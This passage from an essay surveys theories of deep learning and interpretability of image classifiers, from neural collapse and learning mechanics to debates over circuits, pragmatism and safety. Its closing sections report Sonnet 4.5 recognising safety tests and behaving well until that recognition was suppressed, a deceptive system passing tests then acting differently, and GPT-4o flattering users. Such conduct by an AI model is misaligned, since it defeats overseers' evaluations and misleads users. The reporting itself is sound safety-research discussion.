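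*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a similar result for a proposed measure of generalisation. During training, the measure behaved almost identically in a ResNet-18 with collapse and in one where a penalty suppressed collapse. The comparison is not exact because the two networks had training sets of different sizes.

Even on training images, the four properties miss some of what happens late in training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) applies the connectome, a map used in brain imaging to show which regions are active together, to the units of a network. These maps became more variable within each class late in training, while the usual measures showed collapse. The number of units that stay inactive for particular classes also rose sharply.

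Neural collapse precisely describes where training images end up, but explains little about how they get there. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them could collapse just as neatly as one that recognises their shape. The nearest-mean rule is a simple algorithm, but it covers only the last step, after the earlier layers have separated cows from horses.

### Fixed wavelets and random weights

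The theories of Stéphane Mallat and his collaborators also cover the earlier layers. Mallat's scattering networks replace learned filters with wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of several widths and orientations. Mathematicians had long used them to analyse images. The two-weight edge detector, (−1, +1), is one of the simplest wavelets. It turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 and the output becomes 1, 0, 0.

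A scattering network takes the absolute values of such outputs and averages them over a neighbourhood. In this case both rows give 1/3, so the result does not depend on exactly where the edge is. Averaging also loses detail, and a further round of wavelets recovers some of it. Because these filters are not trained, mathematicians can work out in advance how the output changes when an image shifts or stretches.

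Later versions keep the wavelets fixed but learn how to combine their outputs. Such a network can learn to weight horizontal edges twice as heavily as vertical ones, but it cannot change the shape of the edge filters. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) used these networks to test a statistical model of trained weights.

Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, even if the networks are equally accurate. The rainbow model treats the weights of each unit as a random draw from a distribution that both runs share, even though their individual units differ.

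For example, let each unit have two weights, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and compare the images (1, 0) and (0, 1). The product of a unit's two ReLU outputs is 1 if both weights are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1/4. In a layer of four units, the average product could easily be 0 or 1/2. In a layer of 10,000, it will almost certainly be within about 0.01 of 1/4. Two wide layers can therefore give nearly the same similarity for any two images even if their weights differ.

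If two layers agree on all these similarities, the activations of one are approximately a rotation of the other's. This affects the next layer. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), and another represents it as (0, 1). A later unit with weights (1, 0) responds to cats in the first network, but needs the weights (0, 1) to do so in the second. The rainbow model therefore draws the weights of each layer from the shared distribution and then rotates them to fit the layer before. In the simplest version, the distribution is normal, and a unit's weights are

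$$w = A^{\top} C^{1/2} g,$$

where $g$ is a list of independent random numbers, $C$ is the covariance matrix of that layer's weights, and $A$ is the rotation that aligns the previous layer. The covariance matrix records which directions in activation space the layer uses. If a layer has two inputs and the second has zero variance in $C$, no unit in that layer responds to it. In the trained networks, a few directions accounted for most of the variance in the weights.

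Guth and colleagues tested this version by training scattering networks on CIFAR-10, keeping only the covariances, and drawing new weights at random. When the networks were wide enough, the rebuilt ones were about as accurate as the originals. The handmade curve detectors passed a similar test in InceptionV1, but that test covered one group of units rather than the accuracy of a whole classifier.

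The result also challenges the study of single units. If newly sampled random weights work as well as the trained ones, there is no reason to expect a particular unit to have a meaning. Guth and colleagues propose treating the main directions of the covariance matrix as the learned features instead. This fits the idea that features are directions, but it doesn't identify what those directions represent.

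The simplest version of the model appears too restrictive to describe all trained networks, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested the model on networks that use predefined wavelets for part of their processing. The model therefore doesn't rule out meaningful units in InceptionV1, which had to learn its own curve and edge detectors. It also takes the covariances from a trained network and doesn't predict them from the images. However, Guth and colleagues found that the covariances of the activations give approximately the same directions without using the labels, which may be a first step towards such a prediction.

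### Layers derived from an objective

Yi Ma's research group reverses the order and starts by stating what a classifier's layers should achieve. Its objective measures how many bits it takes to store the activations to a given precision. Let the columns of $Z$ be the activation vectors of $m$ images, each with $d$ entries and length 1, and let $Z_c$ contain the $m_c$ images of class $c$. With a permitted error $\epsilon$, the coding rates for all images together and for each class separately are

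$$R = \tfrac12 \log_2\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{m\epsilon^2} ZZ^{\top}\Big), \qquad R_{\text{class}} = \sum_c \tfrac{m_c}{2m} \log_2\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{m_c\epsilon^2} Z_c Z_c^{\top}\Big).$$

The goal is to maximize the rate reduction, $R - R_{\text{class}}$. The activations should take up a lot of space overall, but little within each class. The table gives the rates for four images, two from each of two classes, with four units and $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$.

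| Arrangement of the activations | $R$ | $R_{\text{class}}$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four images at one point | 2.68 | 2.68 | 0 |
| Each class at one point, at right angles to the other | 4.39 | 2.68 | 1.71 |
| All four images at right angles to one another | 6.92 | 4.39 | 2.53 |

The last row shows how this objective differs from neural collapse. Separating the classes raises the score, and so does keeping the two images of each class apart, as long as the classes occupy different dimensions. The objective therefore rewards a network for preserving the difference between a black cat and a white cat.

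ReduNet, the group's first network of this kind, turns each step of gradient ascent on the rate reduction into a layer. For an image with activations $z$ in class $c$, the step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(E z - C_c z), \quad E = \alpha\,(I + \alpha ZZ^{\top})^{-1}, \quad C_c = \alpha\,\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{m_c\epsilon^2} Z_cZ_c^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

with $\alpha = d/(m\epsilon^2)$ and step size $\eta$, after which $z$ returns to length 1. Multiplying by $E$ pushes the activations towards directions that few images use, and subtracting $C_c z$ draws the images of a class together. Both are ordinary matrix multiplications, as in any linear layer, but a formula gives the weights directly from the training data, without backpropagation. Since nobody knows the class of a new image, the network estimates it at each layer from how strongly each $C_c$ responds. This estimate supplies the nonlinearity.

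Its successor, CRATE, applies similar reasoning to transformers. One step compresses the representations of the image patches and closely resembles attention. Another replaces the MLP block and makes the representations sparse, so that most of their entries are zero. With its calculated weights, ReduNet has not matched the accuracy of conventionally trained networks on photographs. CRATE learns its weights by backpropagation and comes much closer, but on ImageNet its original version scored below standard vision transformers of similar size.

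ReduNet's derivation explains every weight, because each one comes from the formula, but CRATE's explains only the form of its layers. Those layers could learn to do something else in training, just as batch normalisation turned out to help for a different reason than its inventors gave. Ma's group measured compression and sparsity inside trained CRATE networks and found that both tended to improve from layer to layer. This is evidence that the layers do roughly what they were derived to do, but it doesn't show that the improvement makes the classifier accurate. The results for these two networks also don't show that ordinary classifiers, which weren't derived from this objective, do anything similar.

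### Learning mechanics

Each of these theories covers only part of a classifier. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use five lines of evidence to argue that such partial results are beginning to form a general science. They call it learning mechanics because gradients move a network's weights during training, much as forces move objects in mechanics. They expect the theory to predict averages and other coarse statistics of training precisely enough that experiments could refute it.

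Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Take a network with two weights that outputs $a = w_1w_2$ times its input and should learn the factor $s$. If the weights start equal and small, then under very small gradient steps

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

Starting from $a = 0.001$, the network takes about 1.0 units of time to get halfway to $s = 4$ and about 3.5 units to get halfway to $s = 1$. A linear network with many inputs can behave like many such pairs side by side, so it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks, which are nonlinear, also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The small case therefore helps predict how larger networks learn, as Rahimi had hoped simple theorems would.

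Very large networks can also be easier to analyse than small ones. As a layer becomes infinitely wide, researchers can describe its units as a population, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Whether the network learns new features depends on how its weights shrink as the width grows. Under one scaling, the features change to fit the data, but under another, the weights barely move during training and the network learns no new features. A theorem that assumes the second scaling may therefore be of little use for understanding feature learning.

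A few measurements obey simple laws, and Simon and colleagues cite neural collapse as an example. Another law relates the step size $\gamma$ to the steepest curvature of the loss. In the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent failed if $\gamma$ exceeded 2 divided by this curvature. In real networks, when every step uses the whole training set, the steepest curvature rises during training until it reaches about $2/\gamma$ and then stays close to that value. The networks therefore train at the threshold beyond which the simple theory predicts failure. Later work explains that training still succeeds because oscillations in the steep direction push the weights towards flatter regions.

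The fourth line of evidence is that theory can replace some of the search for good settings. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, but a suitable scaling rule keeps it almost constant, so engineers can tune a small network and use the same learning rate for a large one. In an interview published by Imbue, a company that funds the work, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge, which helps only if the builder knows how stresses change with size.

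Finally, convolutional networks and vision transformers reach similar accuracy when trained with the same data, computing power and methods. Networks with different designs or starting weights can also develop similar representations, and the similarity tends to grow with size and performance. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends heavily on the similarity measure.

They describe the study of features and circuits as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. Biologists identify parts and their functions, while physicists look for equations that hold regardless of what the parts mean. In the interview, Simon says that quantum physics alone could hardly explain cognition, but that without atomic physics nobody could explain why neurons fire. Learning mechanics might explain why training produces circuits, or when features correspond to directions.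 The study of circuits would supply phenomena for the theory to explain.

The comparison suits the work on curve detectors, which began with people looking at what units respond to. It fits less well with proofs about circuits or counts of successful swaps, which are as quantitative as anything in the five lines of evidence. The division over meaning is harder to resolve, because a law about averages over all classes doesn't include concepts such as "wheel" or "grass". Such a law cannot by itself show whether a classifier recognises trucks by the road beneath them. It also cannot guarantee how one classifier will treat one image, because Simon and colleagues deliberately prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to bounds on the worst case.

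### Objections and replies

Many researchers doubt that such a theory is possible or worth the effort. Simon and colleagues answer several of their arguments, including that decades of searching have not produced one. They reply that today's large networks are recent and show regularities nobody could have observed before, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points explain why past failure is only weak evidence against a theory, but they don't show that one is possible.

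Another objection is that networks simple enough to solve are far too primitive to explain the ones people use. Simon and colleagues accept that a complete account of large language models is a long way off, but they point to partial theories that already help, such as the rule for learning rates. That is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness, though it doesn't show that the partial theories will combine into one. Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework has emerged for networks that are non-linear in both their weights and their inputs.

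Critics also say that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain the behaviour people care about. The authors answer that deep learning needs study at several levels, including a kind of psychology for a model's capabilities and goals, with the study of circuits connecting them. This connection is still mostly a plan. The authors list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems, and without one a law about training cannot predict which features a classifier will learn.

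For image classifiers, perhaps the most serious objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. What a classifier learns depends on its training images, and nobody can write down what makes a grid of pixels a picture of a dog. Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are necessary and that learning mechanics should include both. They hope that a small number of statistics will capture what a network learns from its data, as the covariances do in the rainbow model, but they do not yet know which statistics would do this for natural images. No current theory can reliably predict from the data how quickly the loss will fall as a network grows, although the fall follows a simple law.

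The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do, so human theorists are wasting their time. One reply is that people and AI systems are more likely to make the important discoveries together, and that AI safety will require some human oversight, which a theory people can follow would help with. The argument about oversight holds even if the forecast is wrong. A correct theory that only a machine could understand might improve classifiers, but people would still have to take its explanations on trust.

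In the Imbue interview, Kunin says that the five lines of evidence are not a complete survey and that the group chose the approaches it found most promising, all inspired by physics. A list chosen this way will make the emerging theory look like physics. It also doesn't establish how much of deep learning follows simple laws, because it would leave out the many measurements that follow none.

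## Whether explained classifiers can ground a science of deep learning

Learning mechanics looks for laws about averages over whole networks. Another way to build a science of deep learning is to explain a few networks in detail and generalise from them. The argument for starting with image classifiers has four premises:

1. A science needs some cases that it can explain well.
2. Image classifiers are good first cases, because researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat every experiment.
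3. What researchers learn from classifiers carries over to other networks.
4. This knowledge helps people design better networks and predict what networks will do.

If findings about classifiers don't carry over, the work will still explain some useful networks, but it won't tell anyone much about the rest.

### What counts as a well-explained case

A science can begin without well-explained cases. Robert Boyle measured how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume long before anyone could describe a molecule. But a law about features or circuits has to generalise from particular features and circuits, so researchers need a way to judge whether they have explained one.

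In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require that, at minimum, an explanation refer to real parts of the network, trace the causes from input to output, and make falsifiable predictions. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. A weighted sum would therefore not be a faithful explanation of a network that looks up the same answers in a table.

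Several explanations of one network may pass these tests. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore lists properties for choosing between them. One is that a good explanation is hard to vary. The paper gives an explanation $E$ the score

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score.

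Suppose someone explains a unit as a car detector and uses this to predict, with 90 per cent confidence, whether it will fire for each of 1,000 photographs. When a prediction is wrong, the explanation gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.1. Making an exception for that photograph raises the probability to 0.9, a gain of 3.2 bits, but specifying which of the 1,000 photographs is the exception takes about 10 bits. This lowers the score, so the exception isn't worth adding. If the unit also fires for all 60 photographs of dog faces, adding the three words "or dog faces" gains about 190 bits. The longer explanation is therefore better, and the original was easy to vary.

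According to the paper, an explanation is also better if it ties observations together. Suppose an explanation of ten curve detectors implies that either all of them ignore colour or none does, with equal probability. Each detector then has a 1/2 probability of ignoring colour. If the detectors were independent, the probability that all ten ignore colour would be 1/1,024, but under this explanation it is 1/2. The difference in log probability, 9 bits, measures how much the explanation gains by treating the detectors together. Another merit is fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written.

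These formulas are harder to apply than they look, because an explanation such as "This unit detects curves" comes with no probabilities, and its length depends on the language used. The paper discusses three measures of simplicity that may rank explanations differently, and says a clearer definition is needed. It finds that current methods often neglect simplicity and general laws, and describes compact proofs as promising. Compact proofs fit the formula because they are also judged on both their length and how much they establish.

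### What full access provides

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the study of neural networks to physics done by someone who could measure and move every atom. A trained classifier gives the same activations each time it processes the same image, apart from small rounding differences. Training is harder to repeat exactly, because rounding differences can lead gradient descent to a different solution.

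Understanding a system takes more than access to its internal parts. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe large projects to map the connections in the brain. Neuroscientists expected the maps to explain mental abilities, but a later critic wrote that such efforts had "overpromised and underdelivered". Researchers had also long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what the parts of those circuits do much better once they had proposed the steps that the processing requires. Vilas and colleagues think that many studies of neural networks stop too early, after locating an important component but before explaining what it does.

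Researchers have full access to any network whose weights they hold, including many language models, so access is also no reason to prefer image classifiers. Classifiers do have the advantages that they turn one image into one list of scores and that researchers can draw whatever test images they need, as they did for the curve detectors. Their main disadvantage is the specification problem. It doesn't arise when the task is to pick the largest of four numbers, so simple arithmetic may be a better place to start formal work than photographs.

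### Features that recur and features that don't

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features form in different networks, but they had only anecdotal evidence. Researchers have since developed ways to search for matching features.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares several vision networks using a generator, a network that produces images. The generator makes 1,600 images, and a program records how strongly each unit responds at each place in each image. The program pairs a unit in the generator with a unit in another network if each is among the other's five closest matches. It keeps only the generator units that have a partner in every other network. Several of these units may respond to the same thing, such as edges or faces, so the program groups similar units.

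Finding some pairs of matching units in two networks is weak evidence that the networks share features, because the closest pair will always count as a match, even if one network has random weights. The number of units that match and how closely they match are more informative.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looks for such units in networks of different sizes. It shows the images that most strongly activate matched units in OpenCLIP and in DiT, a transformer, at four sizes up to a DiT with 1.6 billion parameters. OpenCLIP pairs images with captions and DiT generates images, so the matches don't depend on a shared task. But these images are examples, so they don't show what fraction of each network's units recur.

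Other features appear in only one network. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a single autoencoder on the activations of several vision models, so that they all share one dictionary of features. Some of these features fire only for DINOv2, including some that follow lines towards a vanishing point and others that respond to the tilt of the image. The paper suggests that this comes from DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views of the same image. In SigLIP, another model trained on images with text, some features respond both to a thing and to writing about it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that CLIP and DINOv2 develop qualitatively different features.

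A conventional classifier, trained only to name objects, may lack features that matter in other vision models. Such differences between models could still be useful to a general science if researchers learned to predict them from the training task. So far, researchers have mostly explained features after finding them.

### The effect of the random seed

Comparing networks is difficult when a tool produces different results for the same network, as sparse autoencoders did for DINOv2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found the same problem in three language models. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. The problem was worse for TopK autoencoders than for ones that use a ReLU and a penalty.

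If two dictionaries trained on the same network share 30 per cent of their features, a 30 per cent overlap between the dictionaries of two different networks would be weak evidence of how much the networks differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

The percentage may overstate how much the disagreement matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature reappears in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns.

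Even when individual features differ between runs, together they can span the same subspace. One run might find the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). No direction in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this in an artificial model where they knew the true features. A general law might therefore have to refer to planes or larger subspaces, which are harder to describe in words than a single direction.

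### From images to language

Some findings about image classifiers also apply to language models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, patching and circuit searches on both kinds of network, and find similar difficulties, such as results that depend on the random seed. But a curve detector has no obvious counterpart in a network that reads text.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also matches units between language models. The smallest of these comparisons uses versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT with 350 to 410 million parameters, and the largest uses models with 12 to 14 billion. The paper's results suggest that some units recur among networks trained on similar data, whether images or text. They don't show that any unit in a vision model has a partner in a language model, because the paper compares the two kinds of model separately.

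The evidence therefore supports carrying over methods and general patterns more than particular features. It also weakens the case for studying classifiers first, because researchers can learn the same general lessons directly from language models.

### The redesign of AlexNet

In one well-documented case, understanding a classifier led to a better one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without knowing how these networks work, people could improve them only by trial and error. They examined AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

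First-layer filters act on pixels, so one can display them as small pictures. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards. They set all but one activation in a layer to zero, then reversed each operation until they reached the pixels. To undo pooling, they recorded where each maximum came from and put the value back there. After each unpooling step, they applied a ReLU and then the layer's filters in reverse. The result shows which pattern in a particular photograph caused the activation.

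AlexNet's first-layer filters covered 11 by 11 pixels and moved across the image with a stride of four pixels. The pictures showed that these filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, in which fine patterns look like coarse ones because the network samples them at points too far apart. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels if the network samples every fourth pixel, but look different if it samples every second pixel.

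Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

| Networks | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation | Top-5, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AlexNet, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% | – |
| One redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% | – |
| Five AlexNets | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five redesigned networks | 36.7% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
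| Those five plus one with wider middle layers | 36.0% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

The best published error rate, 14.8 per cent, comes partly from widening the middle layers, which Zeiler and Fergus tried as part of a search over layer sizes. The fairest measure of the redesign is the fall in error from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent for a single network.

Even that fall has several possible causes. The new network also had more connections in its middle layers than AlexNet, which lacked some because it was split between two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus also limited the size of the filters' weights after seeing that a few filters dominated the first layer. Halving the stride gives each first-layer filter about four times as many positions, so the network keeps more detail whether or not aliasing was the problem. Zeiler and Fergus didn't report the effect of each change separately, or compare the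 redesign with similar changes made without looking at the filters.

The case still counts in favour of explanation, because the visualisations pointed to specific faults, and fixing them produced cleaner filters and lower error. But this reduction in error was small compared with AlexNet's own. AlexNet was built without these visualisations and reached a test error of 16.4 per cent, while the best entry without a convolutional network scored 26.2 per cent.

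The learned features were also useful on new datasets. Zeiler and Fergus retrained only the last layer on Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 photographs. With 30 training images per class, accuracy was 86.5 per cent, against 46.5 per cent for the same design trained from scratch. However, reusing features in this way does not require understanding them.

### Later designs and failed predictions

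Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, lists more recent successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He credits the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, with leading to better language model designs such as H3 and BASED. Researchers also improved vision transformers by adding register tokens, extra inputs that correspond to no patch of the image. He also counts the study of how transformers represent word order, which helped models handle much longer texts.

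These cases make it unlikely that Zeiler and Fergus were just lucky. However, Potts counts informal analysis and intuition as interpretability, and says that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. By that definition, almost any careful engineer is doing interpretability, so the cases support Rahimi's call for better experiments more than they support formal explanations of circuits.

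Better understanding should also let us correctly predict the effects of interventions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. In a task that labels each part of a scene, its method could suppress "grass" or "sand" without affecting the rest of the scene. An engineer would want this kind of control over a classifier that recognises cows by their background.

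Other predictions failed. Vilas and colleagues describe work that located factual information in particular layers of a GPT model, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as researchers expected. A team at Google DeepMind predicted that a classifier built on interpretable features would be more robust, so they trained small classifiers on the features found by sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of its change of direction, reports that these classifiers mostly did not generalise better to new kinds of data. That result counts against a common reason for explaining classifiers, the hope that a network people can understand will also be more reliable.

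### Whether circuits are the wrong level

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole approach is mistaken because neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour by adding up the effects of single neurons. On this view, researchers should likewise look for patterns across many units to understand a network.

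Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If it captured everything the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something much smaller. They expect the explanation to leave out the unusual cases, where a network is most likely to do harm. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

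The compact proofs somewhat support this argument, because the shortest ones guaranteed much lower accuracy, even for single-layer transformers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to past disappointments, including feature visualisation and saliency maps, both developed for image classifiers, and a study of the language model Chinchilla that took months and explained only part of the behaviour it examined. The record is more mixed than they suggest, since some kinds of saliency map passed the randomisation tests.

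The argument about length applies to a complete explanation that fits in one person's head, which science rarely provides. No biologist can remember everything known about a cell, but biologists can look up the part they need. Similarly, researchers understood the curve detectors largely through one repeated pattern of weights, without memorising every number. Hinton's remark shows that a pedestrian detector can't be simple as a whole, but its parts could still be simple enough to explain.

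Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them. These patterns are often directions in activation space, which many circuit researchers also treat as features. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether to trace the computation that connects one direction to the next. A researcher who doesn't trace it may be able to weaken the direction for "grass" in a classifier without being able to tell which later units were using it.

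Optimists reply that complex systems have often turned out to be understandable. Potts notes that engineers built neural networks, while biologists keep studying systems that nobody designed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, and that researchers can intervene on a network as often as their computers allow. Its author guesses that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, so the failures so far come from a small and young field. Goodfire sells this kind of research, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its best evidence is that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reveal where a species belongs on the tree of life. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also expects interpretability to help scientists understand the patterns that AI systems find in DNA and proteins.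 Such findings show what a model represents, but not that anyone can follow its whole computation.

### Partial explanations for particular tasks

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to work it can test on today's models. The team now starts with a practical goal, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It doesn't claim that complete explanations are impossible.

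Its main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, the language model Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. This partly repaired the test without explaining how the model works, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

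*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is sceptical of research on toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not appear in the systems that matter. It says such projects should have a more convincing link to a practical goal. By that standard, a proof about 34 units that recognise handwritten digits would need to come with a good reason to think its lessons apply elsewhere.

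One critic replies in a comment on the post that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, so a rule that drops projects without early results might have stopped both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, similarly objects that if researchers compare every explanation with simple methods that ignore the network's internals, the work that scores well will survive, and that may not be the work that produces understanding. Rahimi and Recht made much the same complaint about benchmarks in 2017.

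The DeepMind team accepts part of this. Its members want some undirected research to continue, though they disagree about how much the field needs. They also count a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task, which leaves room for basic science. They argue for change partly because they want to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which may come soon. That need not be a goal of a science of deep learning, and someone who wants to know why classifiers work has less reason to hurry. But anyone who claims that explanations will make classifiers more robust has to account for the team's failed prediction.

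### The case for more mathematics

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum essay, argues for slower, theoretical work over quick, practical work. It suggests that without a general theory, methods that work on small networks may never become reliable on large ones. At present, mathematicians mostly add rigour to what researchers have already observed, or build narrow models of it.

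The essay's main comparison is with algebraic topology, which uses algebra to describe shapes. The field began with intuitive ideas, such as whether a shape has a hole. To make these ideas exact, mathematicians had to start with dull details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle so that the order of its corners matters. After long work, they had tools that they could apply to shapes they had never seen. Existing proofs about circuits, by contrast, require someone to run the verifier again for each new network. The essay calls for a theory that would let people derive facts about a new classifier from what they had proved about classifiers in general.

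The essay acknowledges that this might not work. Mathematical physics describes nature, whereas people build neural networks, and a trained network may not have a structure simple enough for mathematics. One commenter replied that networks are as physical as anything else and that existing mathematics may be enough. Another doubted that rigorous theory had produced any significant practical result in deep learning. The rule for carrying learning rates from small networks to large ones is a partial counterexample, although it concerns training rather than features or circuits. The essay also acknowledges that careful mathematics is slow and engineering practice changes quickly, so people may have stopped using today's classifiers by the time there is a theory of them.

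### Safety and faster progress

Even a successful science of deep learning might do little for safety. Some alignment researchers consider it one of the least useful areas to work on. Many academics already study why training works, and most of the basic questions are still open, so a few more researchers may not make much difference. Better understanding could also help people build more capable systems sooner. For example, if someone finds that only part of a component matters, engineers can remove the rest and use the freed compute for a larger model.

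Supporters reply that developers have neglected understanding how models work because trial and error already improves capabilities so well, which leaves easy discoveries for people concerned with safety. They also doubt that behavioural tests will be enough, because a deceptive system could pass every test and then act differently in use. People would therefore need a theory that predicts such behaviour before they build the system. Nobody in the debate expects image classifiers to deceive anyone, so this argument supports studying them only if the methods carry over to systems that might.

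As of August 2025, Potts thought that interpretability had not come close to meeting its safety aims. He noted that when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users extremely, people detected and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour, with no known help from circuit analysis. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is a partial answer to this criticism, because researchers used the model's activations to find misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

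The evidence that understanding improves design also supports the worry about capabilities. Zeiler and Fergus looked inside a classifier, found faults and built a more accurate one. Greater accuracy is welcome in a digit reader or a medical scanner, but the same kind of discovery could make other systems more powerful before anyone knows how to control them or make them safe.
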